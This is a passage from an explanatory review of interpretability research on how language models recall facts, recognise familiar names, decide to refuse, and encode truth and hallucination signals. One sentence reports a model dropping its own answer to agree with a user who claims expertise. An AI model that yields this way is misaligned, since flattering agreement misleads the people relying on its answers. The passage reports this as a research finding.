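| Steps, counting the initial vectors as one | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Wrong answer when Gates replaces the final vectors | 99.5% | 94.95% | 99.4% | 94.35% |
| Wrong answer when only the final vectors are Merkel's | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |

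The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer. In Llama only 33.1% do, and the average path skips less than one layer, so it uses nearly every layer up to its last. The evidence that recall takes several steps is stronger than the evidence that it skips layers, since the great majority of paths in both models need more than one layer.

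Hochman and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is distributed over these layers, which goes a little further than the experiment shows. By their own definition, a layer on the path may retrieve part of the attribute, prepare the name for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. Isolate cannot distinguish these roles, and it treats a layer's attention and MLP as one unit. A fact could be stored mostly in one layer and still need five layers to be usable. The researchers do offer this as a reason why successful edits reveal so little about where a fact is stored, since an edit may work because it changes a necessary step, wherever the knowledge is.

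### Why the final vectors are often not enough

The last row of the table fits the three-stage account less well. If enrichment produced one complete vector for attention to read later, that vector should be enough to give the answer. The researchers put the finished Merkel vectors into every layer above the end of the path and Gates activations into every layer below. Llama then got 44.5% of the facts wrong, and Qwen 56.05%.

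Information about Gates from the lower layers could cause some of these failures by overriding the right answer. But it cannot explain them all, because the failure rates were still 37% and 62.65% when the researchers put the finished vectors into every layer, which removes Gates from the name's positions entirely. In many cases, then, other tokens seem to need the earlier versions of the name's vectors as well as the finished ones, although this test has its own weakness, since early layers don't normally receive finished vectors.

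A further test supports this. The researchers gave each path layer Gates vectors as input but restored its normal output at the name's positions. If the model still gives its original answer, the layer only has to transform the name at those positions. Otherwise, later tokens were reading the name from that layer's input. At least one layer had to pass information to later tokens in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. For the alternative paths, the share was more than 80% in both models.

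About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer as early as layer 0, which surprised the researchers because no layer could have computed the attribute by then. The model may copy the raw name to the last token and do some of the lookup there, which would fit the earlier finding that models can also retrieve facts at later positions.

The model also seems not to need a separate step to identify the person. Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out the name. They could recover the full name from a vector on only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The model can evidently answer a question about Merkel without first forming a vector that encodes "Angela Merkel", or at least without forming one that Patchscopes can decode.

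### Whether the model uses its alternative paths

Researchers had already found redundancy in other tasks. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply "Mary", backup heads supplied it instead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of self-repair in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. Self-repair makes ablation understate how much a head contributes. If a head normally adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and another head adds 2 only when the first is missing, ablating the first lowers the logit by just 1, a third of the head's actual contribution.

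The alternative paths are related to self-repair but not quite the same. In self-repair, a backup head responds to damage automatically. In the Hochman experiments, the researchers deliver unprocessed vectors to a deep layer that would normally receive processed ones, and they find that this layer can begin the computation. This doesn't show that deep layers do so when the early layers have already finished. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may be leftovers from training that normal runs never use.

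The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest Merkel vectors instead of Gates activations, the paths had about the same number of steps (8.99 in Llama instead of 9.47), but ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. Their explanation is that the Gates information forces the model to select an answer earlier, before the wrong one becomes dominant. The change made almost no difference to the primary paths, though the search had fixed their upper limit in advance.

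There are probably more paths than these. The researchers joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, and got at least one new working path for 35.4% of Llama's facts and 32.8% of Qwen's. Their greedy search tries only a small part of the possible combinations, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy.

Different relations tend to use different layers. A broad relation such as the continent of a country sometimes needed fewer layers than a specific one such as the headquarters of a company. But the ranking changed between the two models, and between primary and alternative paths, so this is at most weak evidence of how the models distribute recall across layers.

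### What a single neuron adds

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 MLP neurons, so even an exact path leaves most of the detail unexplained. In work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of the Instruct version, which Meta tuned to follow instructions. They reconsidered three objections that had led most researchers to abandon neurons. The objections were that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, that concepts seem to change their representation from layer to layer, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

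In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds some multiple of its value vector, w, so they treat w as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. They translate w into words with a tool called the J-lens.

In Llama the activation can be positive or negative, because each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, a gate g and a second set u:

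activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7w. If g·x is −3 instead, the gate is closed and the activation is only about 0.3. Because the activation can be positive or negative, a neuron can push in two directions, w and −w, which researchers call its poles.

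Shone and Dunlap illustrate this with neuron 2,760 in layer 28. It adds "John" when the prompt is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w, which points towards "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention "John". Someone who looked only at those texts would see software security and the New Testament and conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

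By this standard, mixed neurons are rare. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron with a single contribution can still respond to several kinds of text. The John neuron responds to at least two, but it counts as having a single contribution because the same word is right in both. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead clusters the texts that activate a neuron, and it found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result because it counts kinds of text rather than contributions.

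Which count matters depends on the purpose. A researcher needs the neuron's contribution to explain why the model wrote "John". Removing the model's knowledge of password cracking also requires considering the inputs, because switching off this neuron would presumably weaken the model's answer about the Gospel too.

Shone and Dunlap's other two findings bear more directly on recall. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched neurons off to see when the model would get a fact wrong. They usually had to switch off many, as the third objection implies, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a fact can be interpretable even when it is spread across many neurons.

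### Neurons compared with SAE features

If neurons are this interpretable, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of neurons and these features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they asked how many units a circuit needs to reproduce a behaviour. They used a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Other examples also place another noun between the subject and the verb.

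For each candidate circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured m, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. The circuit's score is

(m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m in the full model − m with everything averaged)

If the full model has a difference of 5, the circuit 4.6, and the fully averaged model 1, the score is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which gives a score near 0 if the circuit is good.

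About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. Circuits built from SAE features are about as small. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they choose neurons. Their method, RelP, scores each neuron by the change in its activation between two prompts, multiplied by its estimated effect on m. It estimates that effect by holding the model's nonlinear steps fixed, which takes one backward pass instead of the ten the older method took.

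Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Choosing between "have" and "has", however, is a test of grammar rather than factual recall. In a case study of factual recall, Arora and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, including one that maps a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. These neurons are specific to a relation rather than to a single fact, which is roughly what one would expect from the additive account.

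### The dispute over "clean" networks

The interpretability company Goodfire has made the broadest case for neurons as a unit of analysis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. For the remaining activations, the team traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that clearly dominated. A Colorado neuron, for example, also had a rare mode for "tornado".

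Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is easy because random text is seldom about the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, so the descriptions are useful but incomplete. The 2.9% figure is also an average over ordinary text, where any one obscure fact hardly ever comes up, so weak activations could still matter for recalling such facts.

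A month earlier, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata had gone further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, had helped to propose superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron that starts with one concept picks up related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other neurons only look mixed because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat". His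 software had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. The John neuron would mislead such software in the same way.

A comparable project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the new 90%, because it was for GPT-2 XL and the tools and criterion have since changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Most of the increase therefore remains when the model is the same, but some of it may come from a more generous definition of "one meaning". Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what he regards as one thing.

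Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers that definition too loose and thinks that several of Cammarata's examples still have multiple meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He has also argued that explaining part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since neurons can have effects in combination that none of them has alone. Shone and Dunlap's narrower claim is just as open to this second objection but less open to the first, because they ask what a neuron adds in a particular case, which they can check by intervening.

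### Several routes made of readable parts

A model can have several routes to a fact and still use neurons that people can interpret. Hochman and colleagues counted the sequences of layers that can turn "Angela Merkel" into something from which the model can produce "German", while Shone and Dunlap asked what the neurons in such a process contribute. These are separate questions, because a fact could have ten routes made up entirely of neurons with obvious meanings, or a single route made up of neurons that nobody can interpret. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as having several interpretable paths, and they found that it takes many neurons to break a fact, as one would expect if several routes lead to it.

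One of their results may help to explain the alternative paths. If a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, a deep layer can still use vectors that come from much lower down. This explanation is tentative because the two studies measured different things and used different versions of the model. A direct test would check whether the active neurons in one of Hochman's alternative paths also represent concepts such as Germany and languages. If they did not, the readable neurons of a normal run would account for only one of the ways the model can recall the fact.

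Redundancy limits what anyone can do with readable neurons. Identifying every neuron that contributed to "German" in one run gives a good explanation of that run, but removing those neurons may not make the model forget the fact, because other layers may be able to supply it. The same problem affects unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous information. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

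## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it knows a name

The experiments on recall mostly used facts that the model gets right. When a model lacks a fact, it can say so or make up an answer, which is usually a factuality error. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found evidence that Haiku declines to answer by default and that features for familiar names suppress this default. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact asked for.

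### A stand-in for the MLP neurons

Their method uses a transcoder, which imitates the computation of an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks down the activations at one point in a model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis because transcoders let researchers calculate directly how strongly one feature drives another, without tracing the effect through thousands of neurons.

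Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, built a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

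The matrix E_ℓ detects the features of layer ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} converts the features of layer k into a contribution to the MLP output at layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. As with an SAE, training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder alone changes the model's behaviour a good deal. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original in only 50% of tests, although the tests excluded the tokens that were easiest for the model to predict. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. With these corrections,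 the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

The corrections leave gaps in the explanation. Error nodes are uninterpretable, and because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The method showed that it chose "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

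### Attribution graphs

Once attention is fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream, each feature has a linear effect on the input of later features. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection for this prompt. The sum of all the effects on t is its input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the words of the prompt, through features and error nodes, to one output token. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers therefore keep only the most influential parts, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained, and then group similar features by hand.

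A simple example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside this two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Researchers have since made similar swaps in later Claude models.

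The swap was necessary because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as Haiku by a different mechanism. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features first, then tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model. They relied most on changes in Haiku's output, because their technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features and those effects are weak evidence. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

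More systematic checks gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original model, but their predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true computation was known, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behaviour. The penalty on active features can encourage this. Because this error hides steps, it gives more reason to doubt the shortcuts in a graph than an intermediate step like Texas.

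### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, so the model could only guess. When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a person. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

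The attribution graph for the start of the apology shows two competing paths. Sports features promote the names of sports, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, which suggests that they are on by default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the parts of Batkin's name and to a general first-name feature. The "unknown name" features also seem to become active for any name unless something suppresses them.

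When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown the inhibition because it includes only active features. The researchers found it by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts and looking at features active in at least one of them.

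As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chat format adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds another 2, and the threshold is 2. For Batkin, the input is 5, so the feature is active and promotes an apology. For Jordan, the "unknown name" features add nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 4. The input is −1, so the feature is off and nothing competes with the path that promotes "Basketball".

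### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

The mechanism can go wrong without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

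The "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were inactive for Batson. Several of them were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the invented example, they might subtract 2.5 while the partly suppressed "unknown name" features add 1. The input would then be 1.5, still below the threshold. With the refusal suppressed, the model guessed a well-known deep learning paper, which was plausible because Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher.

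Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by strengthening or suppressing the features:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes responds with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
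| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

Most of these results support the proposed circuit. The Karpathy result is especially useful because the intervention corrects an error that the model makes on its own. The failure to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan fits less well. The "known answer" features may outweigh the "unknown name" features for someone so famous, but the graph did not predict this.

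The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They therefore show what the features can do well outside their usual range, which is weaker evidence about their role in a normal run. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in particular contexts, not as an estimate of how often Haiku uses it.

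### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

More systematic evidence comes from smaller open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked each model to complete sentences about every entity, such as one naming a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

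They then analysed the residual stream at the last token of each name with existing SAEs, which use these formulas:

a(x) = JumpReLU_θ(x W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(x) = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

Here a(x) lists the feature activations for a residual stream vector x, each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and θ contains the features' thresholds. Training minimises ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀, where the last term counts the active features. (The penalty in the simpler SAE described earlier depends on how large the activations are.)

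For every feature and every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separation score:

s_known = share of known names on which the feature is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

The score for unknown names is the same difference reversed. To find a general feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that scored 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.2 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.6 for all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

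The activations of these features had almost no correlation with token probability (at most 0.07), which is evidence against the possibility that they detect improbable strings of tokens instead of unfamiliar entities. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-name feature was active more often in all three models, as expected for unfamiliar songs, but some titles may have appeared in the training data, and in the Gemma models the feature missed almost half of the songs.

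### Steering refusals and attention

The SAEs were trained on the base models, but their features also affected the fine-tuned chat models. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction while asking Gemma 2 2B about unknown entities, its refusal rate rose to almost 100%. Removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses a recognition mechanism already in the base model.

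Adding the known-name direction had less effect. It reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were again strong, as the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Stronger steering did not always produce more refusals. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. At a steering strength of 200 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

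The same features also affect recall. In the three-stage account of recall, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract attributes from the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that such heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to known names than to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

The average reduction was significantly larger than the effect of a random SAE feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. For the second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly larger in nine. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a model both more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve attributes. The attribution graphs for Haiku could not have shown that second effect, because they hold attention fixed.

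### Other models and languages

Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts later replications and extensions of the work on attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. These support the wider use of the method, but the circuit for names needs to be tested separately.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied Polish names in twelve models from four families. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in every family. Only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer without intervention, and Brzezinka steered it along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised its refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity reduced the rate for unknown ones from 73% to zero. The effect is clearer in both directions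 than in Haiku or Gemma 2, though it comes from a single model.

The familiarity signal also depends little on the language of the question. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same entities, and vice versa, in six models. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their original AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen well-known name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When tested on names that were not in the training set, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik, a Polish model family, but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. The names were the same in both languages, so the experiment tested changes in the wording around a name, not recognition of translated names.

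In some models, familiarity seems to be a matter of degree. The correlation between the probe's score and the number of Wikipedia page views for a person or place was 0.57 in the largest Bielik model, but only about 0.1 in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3 14B. Training on Polish text seems to be the reason, since the correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in a version trained further on Polish. A graded signal would fit the weak activation of the "known answer" features for Karpathy, although nobody has run the same test on Haiku.

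Refusal may not be the default in other models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each question they measured

Δ = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an admission of ignorance

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. On average, Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the questions that had no answer. The researchers traced Δ to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Multiplying the outputs of the answering components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying the abstaining components, even a thousandfold, did little to stop unsupported answers.

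This looks like the reverse of Haiku, where refusal is the default and recognition suppresses it. But the studies are hard to compare directly, because Nguyen and colleagues used questions about unsettled matters and texts that lacked the answer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used names. A model might refuse by default when asked about unfamiliar people and still answer by default when a passage lacks the necessary information. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that Haiku's default applies to language models in general.

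### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The Karpathy error suggests that Haiku's "known answer" features depend partly on the name and not only on whether the model has the fact. Ferrando's definition has the same limitation, since it counts a film as known if the model can state its director and year, even if the model cannot name the screenwriter. A model that relies on such a feature to decide whether to answer will tend to answer a question about the screenwriter too.

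Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and knowledge for the same names. The study used four Bielik models and the question "Who is …?", asked about famous, obscure and invented athletes, 42 of each. A probe could distinguish famous from invented names almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. It was not merely detecting invented strings, since simple measures of how concentrated the activations were could also separate famous athletes from obscure real ones. Correct answers about the famous athletes depended much more on the size of the model:

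| Bielik model | Fully correct, of 42 | Key facts correct, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The first column counts athletes for whom all five sampled answers passed a strict judge, which sometimes failed answers only because they were cut off. The second column allows for harmless omissions. By either measure, the smallest model recognised far more athletes than it could describe correctly. It typically identified a real athlete and then added an invented achievement.

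Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer among the models' 2,520 answers, which included answers about invented athletes. A model can therefore contain an almost perfect signal that a name is unfamiliar and still make up a biography, but in Haiku the equivalent signal appears to be connected to refusal.

Behavioural tests also show that models with similar knowledge can refuse at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave responses that matched the description of the entity for 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, which implies that Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 49.4% of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* considers too many for a useful model.

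Recognition can also fail in current models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognised 14% to 20% of invented names. These figures come from the models' answers, so they do not show whether an internal familiarity feature was wrong or was correct but did not determine the answer.

A better basis for refusal would be a signal that depends on the fact requested as well as the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one at the end of the question, just before the chat model begins its answer. They compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong, leaving out refusals. In an earlier 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the best feature distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". This signal is much weaker than name recognition, but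 it is closer to the one a model would need to avoid the Karpathy error.

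## Predicting false answers from internal activations

A detector that reads a model's activations could warn users that an answer is probably false without looking anything up. Features that respond to familiar names are not enough for this, because a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact. Researchers have therefore looked for activation patterns that distinguish false answers from true ones. Simple classifiers can detect such patterns, but the patterns often change with the type of question. There is little evidence that the neurons involved in these patterns cause the false answers.

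### Truth directions

An older claim is that true and false statements separate along a direction in activation space. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the residual stream at the full stop, a position that patching had linked to the models' true-or-false judgements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true statements clustered apart from false ones. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, a common way to compute steering vectors.

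The direction generalised to new subjects. Probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their opposites correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes were not simply detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that would make the statement false. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on some sets of such statements.

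Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects the output. They had Llama 2 13B label Spanish translations as true or false, and added a truth direction derived from statements about cities to the activations for false translations. This moved the model's judgement 85% of the way to its usual judgement of true ones. A direction from logistic regression classified the translations about as well but moved the judgement only 33% of the way. A direction derived from probable and improbable text moved it 70% of the way, although it was a poor classifier of truth in general. True Spanish translations are almost always more probable than false ones, so some of the 85% may also come from probability.

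Learning a direction that separates true statements from false ones can help a model trained only to predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next.

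Later studies mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how general these directions are. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random false statement gets a higher score for falsehood than a random true one. Suppose three false statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score true statements higher than false ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83, even though a detector that flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing.

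Truth directions depend heavily on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They had probably learned whether a city and a country belong together, which is a sign of truth in "Paris is in France" and of falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, a truth direction emerged only in much later layers.

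How well a probe detects a false statement also depends on why the statement is false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on each, so a general truth direction exists. However, steering along it slightly reduced the model's performance, whereas steering along directions specific to one type made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction, even though researchers can use it to detect false statements.

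### Hallucination neurons

Most of this work uses statements that are given to the model and concern facts it has very likely stored. When a model produces a false answer itself, it may not have stored the correct one. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP neurons whose activations predict such false answers. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, excluding refusals. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that stated the answer.

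The researchers measured what each neuron contributed at those words. If neuron j has activation a_j and value vector w_j, its contribution score, called CETT, is

CETT_j = ‖a_j w_j‖ / ‖Σ_k a_k w_k‖

A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to an MLP output of length 20 scores 0.05. The score is a ratio of lengths, so it is the same for both of a neuron's poles, whether the neuron adds w or −w.

A logistic regression then estimated the probability that an answer was false from the scores x of all the neurons, as σ(θ·x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimised

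prediction error + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

The second term is an L1 penalty, like the one in the simpler sparse autoencoder, and sets most of the weights θ to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, for hallucination-associated neurons. They included correct answers and the words around the answers as negative examples when training the classifier, to avoid selecting neurons that respond to answers or text in general.

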